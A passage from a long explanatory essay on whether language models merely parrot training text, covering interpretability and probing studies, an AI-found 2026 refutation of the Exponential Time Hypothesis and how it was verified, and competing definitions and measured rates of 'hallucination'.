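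Later work largely removed this objection. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) probed for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Linear probes could then read the board, and researchers could edit the model's representation of it with equally simple changes. This coding suits the task because a legal move depends on whose discs are whose, and the rule is the same for both colours. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested a linear probe and found it 99% accurate. The probe closed 92% of the gap between perfect accuracy and a baseline that places every disc but never flips any, so the model represents the results of the flips, which are the hard part.

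Othello-GPT, a small network trained on one game with fixed rules, shows that predicting the next token can produce an internal model of what the tokens describe. This result doesn't establish how often the same thing happens in a chatbot, whose training text covers medicine, gossip and fiction.

### Intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, examined the company's commercial chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or rhyming. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by suppressing or activating those features in the original model.

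Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it could have done by recalling a sentence that mentions both cities. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not give that result. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both an association and an intermediate step.

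The rhyme experiment tested how far ahead the model computes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Although the model outputs one token at a time, it had computed possible rhymes before starting the second line, instead of finding one only at the end. These features also affected the words before the rhyme, making the model more likely to write "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with a rabbit. In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its next line with that word 70% of the time.

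In the addition example, the model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the answer at about 92. Another used the final 6 and 9 to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This was not the method the researchers found, but it is taught in school, and the training text must contain many descriptions of it.

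The last-digit features were also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of academic references, they helped predict the year of a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This reuse of one calculation in such different contexts is hard to explain if the model only stores word sequences. The model's explanation of how it adds is much closer to parroting than its addition is. Users who ask a chatbot how it reached an answer may get a plausible textbook method, which can help them check the answer themselves but is poor evidence of what the model did.

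Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present the successes. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems they studied. Their method may have missed planning in the others, or the model may not always plan its rhymes. Their examples show that these mechanisms exist in one model, but not how much of its ordinary output depends on them.

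### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted each planet's next position with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately from their shapes, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that applies to much else. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned Newton's law or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did.

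Their test depends on what a model does with a small amount of new data. A student who understands gravity needs only a few examples to learn a related task, while someone who has only memorised the shapes of orbits has to start almost from scratch. The researchers gave the trained model additional examples that showed the force on a planet, and had it predict the force in other cases. They then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance:

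F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so it was capable of finding the law.

Vafa and colleagues also tested models on Othello. If a model's way of learning relies on the board, it should treat two different move lists alike whenever they lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. Training raised the scores of four other types of network, to between 0.56 and 0.68. When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones.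 The models seemed to have kept the information they needed to predict a legal move and to have represented the rest less accurately.

This is compatible with the earlier Othello results. Those probing and editing experiments show that a model represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model also uses it when learning something new, and theirs mostly did not.

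The failure with gravity depended partly on the original training setup. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that the transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It had learned only an imprecise map of space, and calculating gravity requires accurate distances. They replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. When the model received 100 past positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998). When it received only the last two, the probe could read the gravitational force instead (about 0.999).

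So a transformer can acquire something like Newton's account, but accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues used a simpler version of the task and looked for forces with probes, so they did not show that their model would pass the original test of learning from new data. Their ellipse-fitting model also predicted long stretches of an orbit better than the force-based one, because it had more past positions to draw on and noise affected it less. This result counts against equating understanding with reliability.

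### Memorised books and reversed rules

Language models sometimes repeat their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the other attempts recovered part of a first chapter before the text drifted from the original. Memorisation varies greatly between books, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that models had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*. It also found that larger models generally posed a higher risk of reproducing memorised text, so increasing a model's size doesn't simply replace recitation with something more abstract.

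"Parrot" is a fair description for these passages, but a poor guide to whether the output is correct, because an exact recitation of *1984* is an accurate answer to a request for its text. Recitation becomes a problem when a model gives the familiar answer to an altered version of a question.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested for this with questions about industrial maintenance. Each question describes a rule based on equipment readings and asks which action to take. The paper reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "greater than" became "less than", and added the option "None of the above", which was now the correct choice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the old answer 63% of the time and the correct one 21% of the time. Two other models also favoured the old answer. Newer models may do better, and some of the errors might be less serious than they seem, because an engineer who saw an implausible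 rule might also assume a typing mistake and answer the question that the author probably meant. But the result matters to anyone who uses a model to apply rules exactly as written, including unusual ones.

These tests are easy to misread because a model that gives the same answer after a problem is changed may have understood the problem or ignored the change. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) starts from the reasonable idea that superficial changes shouldn't affect someone who understands a problem. But in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), models coped better with altered problems when they had been trained to write down their intermediate results less often, which the paper attributes to their falling back on recognising patterns. A good test has to include changes that should alter the answer as well as changes that shouldn't.

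Relying on patterns doesn't neatly separate models from people either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that both do so for everyday questions about cause and effect, because it suits the problems they usually face. This is a reason not to treat every such error as proof that a model represents only word sequences, but it doesn't make the maintenance advice any safer.

### A correct method with the wrong facts

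The editing experiments matter for trust because they show that a model can use an internal representation properly and still give a wrong answer if the representation itself is wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, the model went through the same two steps as before and gave the wrong capital for the state containing Dallas. When Li and colleagues changed a square, Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal on a board that didn't match the game. The researchers caused these errors deliberately, but gaps or mistakes in training data could have the same effect. Such errors may be harder to notice than random ones, because related answers will agree with each other. A follow-up question could produce another answer based on the same mistake.

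A representation can also be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained could be relied on to predict a planet's next position, at least for solar systems like those in its data. But it had no usable law of gravity and could not be relied on for the force on the planet, which no one could have learned from its excellent record on positions. Before relying on a model, people would need to see how it had performed on the task they had in mind, including cases where the familiar answer is wrong.

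## The 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and why people believed it

A system that can only repeat or reshuffle its training text should be no help with a question nobody has answered. Open problems in mathematics test this well, because there is no published solution to memorise and others can check a proposed one. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture about the limits of computation.

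### Switches and rules

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is about 1,000 for 10 switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

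Cleverer methods need fewer attempts, but until 2026 the work grew exponentially with all of them. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this was unavoidable. They hypothesized that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n switches needs time 2^(cn). If c were 1/10, the work would double with every ten extra switches.

Nobody had proved the hypothesis, yet by Anthropic's count more than 800 papers assumed it or a stronger version. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, partly explains this confidence. In it he published a two-year-old draft about similar conjectures. His first reason for believing them was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, though he added that this was not mathematical evidence.

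### What the models found

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, is complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's account of the result. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, and even counts the solutions, in a time whose main factor is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The hypothesis requires the exponent to be at least a fixed fraction of n. Here the fraction is roughly log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 1/2 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

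The algorithm is therefore useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules), which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory. It also does not speed up the best methods for other hard problems, such as the Travelling Salesman, and whether P equals NP remains open. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, although Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

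Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input", and that Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The site that hosts the paper labels its text as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding as "some parts". "No human input" describes only the search. People had posed the problem, and the paper cites 92 earlier works. OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

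AI also settled other famous problems that autumn. One was the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Another was the unique games conjecture, one of 372 open problems that OpenAI's models solved in a single release, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

### Why chance and a checker are not enough

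Someone who favours the parrot description could say that the model shuffled known ideas at random until a proof checker accepted the result. To calculate how good the shuffling would have to be, suppose the proof has 1,000 steps, only one route leads to the theorem, and the system picks the right next step with probability p each time, independently of its other choices. Suppose also that the checker examines complete proofs instantly and at no cost. Each attempt succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰.

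| Chance of a right step | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 10³⁰¹ |
| 90% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 99% | 0.004% | 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 3 |

A system that got each step right 90% of the time would need about 10¹⁹ times the age of the universe to find a proof, even at a billion attempts a second. Random recombination would be right far less often than that, because there are so many possible next steps. At 99%, nearly every attempt would still fail, but a system with a checker would find a proof after about 23,000 tries.

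These assumptions are crude. A theorem can have many proofs, but even a billion billion routes would raise the chance in the 90% row to only about 10⁻²⁸. A more serious objection is that a checker can reject a bad step immediately. If a proof needed only valid steps, and half of all guesses were valid, about 2,000 guesses would be enough. But a valid step may lead nowhere, because any set of axioms has endless irrelevant consequences and a checker accepts all of them. The system still has to choose the useful steps, with little help from the checker.

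Anthropic's token count gives a rough idea of how selective the model was. If each step took 14 tokens, 14 million tokens would be enough for 1,000 complete attempts. To expect one success among them, the model would have to choose the right step about 99.3% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because the real search probably included abandoned approaches and repairs. It also doesn't show how the model selected its steps or whether doing so counts as understanding.

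### Where the trust came from

The companies' announcements were weak evidence. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive had said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from Paul Erdős's collection, when it had only found solutions already in print. Good writing can't explain the trust either. Bender and colleagues had warned that fluent text could make people believe things they shouldn't, but Novaknown cites a report in *Science* that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

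Much of the trust came from Lean, the proof assistant. Both companies released proofs in Lean's language, and its checker confirmed that every step followed. The check is mechanical, so it works the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

Lean can't confirm that the theorem in the file is the one in the paper, and Novaknown describes how the companies handled this. At Anthropic, AI models compared the two theorems, and other instances of the same models had reviewed the Lean proof. Copies of a model may well misread a definition in the same way, which weakens such a review. OpenAI's Lean proof established a slightly slower running time than its paper did, but that time still refutes the hypothesis. Both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers used a model of an ordinary computer.

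Outsiders worked on these gaps. Szeider examined OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand. Carlos Toledo used tools written with Claude to produce further machine checks connecting the two models of a computer. Reading a formal statement is much less work for a person than checking an entire proof, and Anthropic kept its statement file short for that reason.

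Other researchers made the argument easier to follow. By October 28, two days after the announcements, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, giving up the best running time for clarity. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas behind its constructions were their own, but that ChatGPT was invaluable in exploring definitions and approaches. A short proof lets more people look for mistakes and gives them a reason, independent of the original papers, to believe the result.

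Few experts follow every important proof in their own field. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow says he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise. He also says he gave up on fully understanding several celebrated proofs and trusted their authors and other readers. He hadn't verified OpenAI's proof when he wrote that it was safe to consider the hypothesis "toast". His confidence was partly second-hand, but it was based on a machine check and on colleagues who had rebuilt the argument.

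Reputation can mislead without such checks. László Babai was already a leading figure when he announced a fast algorithm for comparing networks. Fourteen months later, Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, which Babai then repaired. OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to organise the study of its proof, and they seem to have been aware of how much their names might influence others. They took no payment and told colleagues, "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim."

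### Questions that have no checker

A proof checker needs a claim stated in a precise language and fixed rules of inference. "Is this mole dangerous?" has neither. The answer depends on the mole, the patient's history and perhaps a biopsy, and those facts can't be derived from axioms. "Should I take this job?" also depends on what the person wants. Code falls in between, because a program can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tested.

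Some answers to a 3-SAT problem require more trust than others. If a chatbot offers a setting of 300 switches, the user can check it against the list of rules without trusting the chatbot, but there is in general no known quick way to check a reply that no setting works. Everyday questions have a similar asymmetry. A user can look up a court case that a chatbot cites, but it's much harder to confirm that no relevant case exists, or that two drugs don't interact dangerously.

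Checking also hides failures. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's models solved under 10% of the problems they received for the October release, and readers saw the successes after the company had selected them. Someone who asks a chatbot a hard question gets an unfiltered answer, which may be a guess. The record in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how often an unchecked answer will be right, even if the same model produces both.

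Some mathematicians check AI proofs partly by reconstructing them. In *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, Bryce Kerr says that he asks an AI for a proof's main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. This works because Kerr can recognise a step that fails. A patient who asks a chatbot to explain its diagnosis usually can't spot the errors in the explanation.

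### What the result says about parrots

In February 2026, before these results, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that current AI already has general intelligence by reasonable standards. They answered the parrot objection by pointing out that language models can solve new, unpublished mathematics problems. They also thought it unfair to demand revolutionary discoveries, since very few people make any. The refutation considerably strengthens their point about mathematics, because specialists had worked on the problem for 27 years and mostly expected the opposite result.

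It gives less support to their larger claim. General intelligence has to extend across many kinds of task, and success in a field with exact rules and automatic checking is limited evidence of ability in other fields. Strong models can fail at tasks that look much easier, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the maintenance questions in *DiagnosticIQ*, where it usually gave the old answer after a rule was reversed. But a sceptic who makes this argument has given up the claim that language models can't produce anything new.

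Another possible reply is that the model only combined existing methods. An earlier case provides some evidence for this. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem of Erdős's, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything "fundamentally new" but had "executed like an amazing mathematician". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Andrew Sutherland suggested to Scientific American that a problem's reputation for being hard can put people off trying it. Belief in the Exponential Time Hypothesis may have discouraged people in the same way, since few will spend years looking for an algorithm they think doesn't exist.

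If so, the achievement may reflect where people had looked as much as what the model can do. That still doesn't support the parrot description, because most human mathematics combines existing methods too. Gasarch joked in *AI, Math, the document-drop* (2026), on Computational Complexity, that AI was "merely combining known ideas" and writing them up badly, unlike most mathematicians. If "recombination" includes finding a proof that specialists had missed, calling a system a recombiner gives no reason to expect it to fail on new problems.

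Defenders of the phrase can also say that it was only ever meant for the language model, not for the whole system, which includes a proof checker and human editors. Bender restricts the phrase to language models that generate text, which is consistent with this defence. The distinction helps explain why the published result is reliable. It explains less well where the proof came from, because a checker only accepts or rejects what it receives, and Anthropic credits the core algorithm to the model. A defender could add that post-training on checkable problems has made such a model very different from those of 2021. That is quite possibly true, but then the phrase no longer describes the models people now use.

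## Invented content in news summaries and the technical meaning of "hallucination"

"Hallucination" entered computing long before ChatGPT. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, traces the term to 1982, when John Tait complained about a text-reading program called FRUMP. The program found what it expected in a text, regardless of what the text said, and gave no sign that it was in difficulty.

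In image processing, the word described a useful ability. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, combined a few tiny pictures of a face, each 12 by 16 pixels, into one of 96 by 128. Their program predicted the missing detail from a collection of other faces, and they called the additional pixels "in effect, hallucinated". The program came much closer to the original photographs of faces than a standard enlargement method, though it did worse with other subjects. Baker and Kanade acknowledged that the process added no new information, but they expected it to make people much more confident about whether they had seen the person before, and counted this as an advantage.

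In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) applied the word to faulty translations that were "completely untethered from the source material", which they thought would badly damage users' trust. The public learned the word after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023, and the University of Cambridge (2023) announced a new definition, in which an AI "produces false information". A true statement can't be a hallucination under that definition, but it can under the one that researchers on summarisation were already using.

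### What BBC journalists and machines added

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied summaries of BBC news. Their dataset pairs each of 226,711 articles with the journalist's introductory sentence, which serves as its summary. They trained several systems on most of these pairs and picked 500 of the remaining articles at random. Three trained annotators compared each article with five summaries, one from each of four systems and one from the journalist. They marked any words the article did not support, but accepted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article.

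The annotators sorted the unsupported words into two types. An intrinsic hallucination uses material from the article but misrepresents it. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system's summary began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article described Khan only as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival and named Boris Johnson as the current mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the article does not contain. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", although the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

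The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked. A summary can contain both types. The last column gives the percentage of summaries that had such words but were judged true by all three annotators in a second round, when they used Wikipedia and Google.

| Who or what wrote the summary | Misrepresents the article | Adds to the article | Either | Either, but true |
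|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not checked |

By this measure, the journalists hallucinated more often than the best system. Their introductions often included facts missing from the rest of the article, which Maynez and colleagues presumed were true. Even the journalists' "misrepresentations" could be accurate. For example, if an article mentioned Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, a journalist who wrote "President Obama" would have combined them in a way the text did not support.

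Most of what the systems added was false. Even for the pretrained system, only about 11% of the summaries with unsupported words were true. These systems are now very old, so the percentages can't be used to judge current chatbots.

That 11% is also a strict count, because one false detail was enough for a whole sentence to count as false. Another system, which the annotators did not assess, correctly added that the mayoral election was in 2016, but in the same sentence it invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

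Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, looked at names, dates and numbers separately. They used the same BBC dataset and a newer model, BART, whose 800 summaries contained 2,838 such details. The articles did not support 32% of them, but almost half of the unsupported ones were true. One article described a chameleon that a dog walker had found at Marl Park, and the summary said the park was in Cardiff. The article did not mention Cardiff, but the location was correct, and helpful to anyone who didn't know the park. But in a summary about a siege at a Sydney café, the model gave the café a false name, "Waverley".

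Cao and colleagues found that probability partly separated the true additions from the false ones. They used another model to estimate how likely each detail was, given the article and the rest of the summary. The average probability was 0.76 for details that the article supported, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. A classifier that used these estimates correctly labeled details as true or false 91% of the time. So a model could often have identified the false details as doubtful, although nothing in the finished sentence would have warned a reader.

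The word "hallucination" suggests that the system misread the article, which did sometimes happen, as with Sadiq Khan. But the systems had also learned from journalists to include facts from outside the article. In roughly three-quarters of the training pairs, the journalist's sentence included a name or number missing from the article. When Cao and colleagues trained BART on a higher proportion of such pairs, more of its details were false, yet its score on ROUGE, a standard measure of overlap with the journalist's wording, went up. The system was imitating the form of a journalist's introduction without always having the journalist's knowledge, which is closer to what people mean by "parrot" than to a disorder of perception.

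### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with the source text, and factuality is agreement with the world. The two can come apart in either direction.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | An accurate summary of an accurate article | "Sydney is the capital of Australia", from an article with that mistake |
| The source does not support it | "Cardiff" in the chameleon story | "Nigel Goldsmith" |

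Maynez and colleagues count everything in the bottom row as a hallucination, while the Cambridge Dictionary's definition covers the right-hand column. Only "Nigel Goldsmith" is a hallucination under both. The sentence about Sydney is false because the article was wrong, and the summariser reproduced it accurately, as it was supposed to.

A true answer can contradict its source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine giving a model a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asking where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. They expect a researcher on summarisation to call this a hallucination and a researcher on general question answering to disagree.

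Which standard matters depends on the task. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what that contract says, so even a true addition about how such contracts usually work could mislead. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug wants the truth, so a faithful summary of an unreliable web page doesn't help. A faithful summary can also be useless. Maynez and colleagues point out that a system could score perfectly on faithfulness by copying the article's first sentence, because the article always supports it. They would accept true additions that improve the summary, but they reported that researchers had not agreed on whether to allow them.

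### One set of answers, three rates

The choice of standard can change a published rate enormously. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected 900 answers from three small models to general-knowledge questions. Each question came with one or more short reference answers, R. They compared two rules for deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination:

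- Faithfulness: the answer contains some claim c that R does not support (R ⊭ c).
- Factual correctness: the answer contains some claim c that R contradicts (R ⊨ ¬c), or a specific claim that is false.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference answer is "Canberra". The model answers, "Canberra, where parliament moved in 1927." The date is correct but absent from the reference, so the answer is a hallucination under the first rule but not the second.

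A human annotator who applied the second rule found hallucinations in 51% of the 300 answers from one of the models, Mistral-7B. Most tests of this kind use an automatic judge instead, because human labels are expensive. When GPT-5.4 judged the same answers, it found hallucinations in 99% of them with instructions based on faithfulness and in 59% with instructions based on factual correctness. Even with the factual correctness instructions, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the annotator on 57 answers, flagging 40 that the annotator had accepted and accepting 17 that the annotator had flagged.

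Another judge, Claude Opus 4.7, gave 54% and 52% with the same two sets of instructions. It apparently applied the first set much less strictly than GPT-5.4 did, though Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why. A published rate can therefore depend on how the judge interprets an instruction that few readers will see.

### Hundreds of papers and no agreed definition

*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) found that "hallucination" had no consistent definition in 2023. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases and found 333 papers that defined the term for language models, either directly or by reference to another paper. Even within machine translation, some researchers described hallucinations as "fluent but inadequate" and others as "abnormal and unrelated". Some authors wanted a different word, and Maleki and colleagues counted "stochastic parroting" among the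 viable replacements.

Later work has not settled what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues would count a reply such as "I don't know" separately from hallucination because it warns the user. Of the 24 lead authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

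In medical imaging, the word is again used in a sense close to the one Baker and Kanade gave it in their work on faces. Programs now sharpen noisy scans in a similar way, and Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, show examples in which the sharpened image contains a lesion that the patient does not have. They found existing definitions inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Researchers disagree about whether the term covers the removal of real structures as well as the addition of false ones, and whether the image must look realistic or can be dreamlike.

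Xia and colleagues recommend defining a hallucination narrowly, as a fabricated abnormality or artefact that looks realistic but is false. They call the removal of a real lesion an "illusion" instead. A program that erased every tumour from its scans could then have a hallucination rate of zero, and a hospital that looked only at that rate would miss an error that might kill a patient. AI-written medical notes that leave something out raise the same problem. When there is no true image to compare with, the definition changes to any structure that the scanner's measurements do not support, which tests faithfulness rather than factuality.

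### Comparing published rates

Two rates may also differ because they count different things. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for hallucination detectors, points out that similarly named scores can measure quite different abilities if one applies to whole answers and another to single claims or phrases. The BBC summaries show how large the effect can be. Cao and colleagues found that 32% of details lacked support, and their summaries contained about 3.5 details each. If the unsupported details occurred independently, the share of summaries with at least one would be

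1 − 0.68^3.5 ≈ 74%

Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw 32% for one product and 74% for another would probably prefer the first, even if the two behaved identically.

Abstentions cause a similar problem. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 10% measured over all questions, 14% over the questions it tried to answer, or 25% over those it did not answer correctly. If "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, as it effectively does in some tests, the rate is 40%.

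Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean to say that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". They propose that test designers always state what they treat as the truth and what happens when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if any claim in it is false by that standard. This would make tests easier to compare, but designers would still have to decide whether a claim missing from the reference is false or merely unknown, which is the question in dispute over "Cardiff".

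Even under the same rule, a lower hallucination rate may not mean a more accurate model. Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra detail from a set of answers and judged them again by the faithfulness standard. Among answers that the human annotator had accepted as correct, the share that the judge flagged fell from 53% to 23%. A developer could get much of that improvement by training a model to give shorter answers, but users would lose true information as well as false.

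## "Bullshit", "confabulation" and "fabrication": the dispute over a better word

Most researchers who disagree about what counts as a hallucination still use the word, but others want to replace it. Their main objection is that a hallucination is a false perception, and a model that only processes text doesn't perceive anything. Each replacement implies a different explanation of what goes wrong, and so different advice about when to believe a chatbot.

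### A false perception

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with nothing outside the person to cause it. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) points out that language models have no sensory experiences and so can't mistake false ones for real. A model that cites a non-existent court case has made the case up rather than perceived it.

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that a chatbot can give a false answer without malfunctioning, because it runs the same procedure when it picks "Sydney" as the capital of Australia as when it picks "Canberra". Someone who hears that the chatbot "hallucinated" may instead imagine a lapse in a process that normally keeps track of the world, as when Macbeth sees a dagger floating in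 front of him but can normally rely on his eyesight.

The objection is weaker when the system has an input it can get wrong. The summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor misrepresented an article in the model's context, which is at least a little like misreading. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) accept "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs, which sometimes insert words nobody spoke, especially when the sound is faint or noisy. They mean only that the errors resemble human hallucinations, since the software hears nothing. The same reasoning could cover a chatbot that describes an object that isn't in a photograph.

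Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), writing from a university psychiatry department, object for a different reason. In *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, they argue that the usage stigmatises people who hallucinate. Their editorial does not measure whether attitudes to patients have changed, so the size of the harm is unknown. Such harm would be a reason to avoid the word even if the word described the models perfectly, but it has no bearing on how reliable the models are.

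### Filling a gap in memory

Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation", the production of a false memory without any intent to deceive. It occurs, for example, in dementia and after some brain injuries. Someone who can't remember the morning may give a detailed account of a trip to the shops and believe it. Smith and colleagues think the term fits a language model, which builds a plausible answer from learned patterns and the context.

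Unlike "hallucination", "confabulation" implies that errors will occur where the model's information runs out. Research broadly supports this, since models fabricate more about concepts that are rare in their training text. De Boer and colleagues add that the wording of a question affects both people and models. Eyewitnesses who are asked how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other may remember broken glass that wasn't there. Similarly, a model is more likely to answer falsely if asked to explain why vaccines cause autism. Both may also say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it. Anyone who takes the comparison seriously would be careful with obscure subjects and avoid putting the expected answer in the question.

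De Boer and colleagues stress that language models and confabulating patients behave alike but through different mechanisms. Patients have gaps in their memory of their own past, while a model has no personal past to forget. Experience with confabulating patients therefore doesn't help a doctor predict which drug doses a chatbot will get wrong. People who confabulate also usually believe what they say, whereas a model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its internal estimate of its accuracy. Some false answers may therefore be easier to catch than the word "confabulation" suggests.

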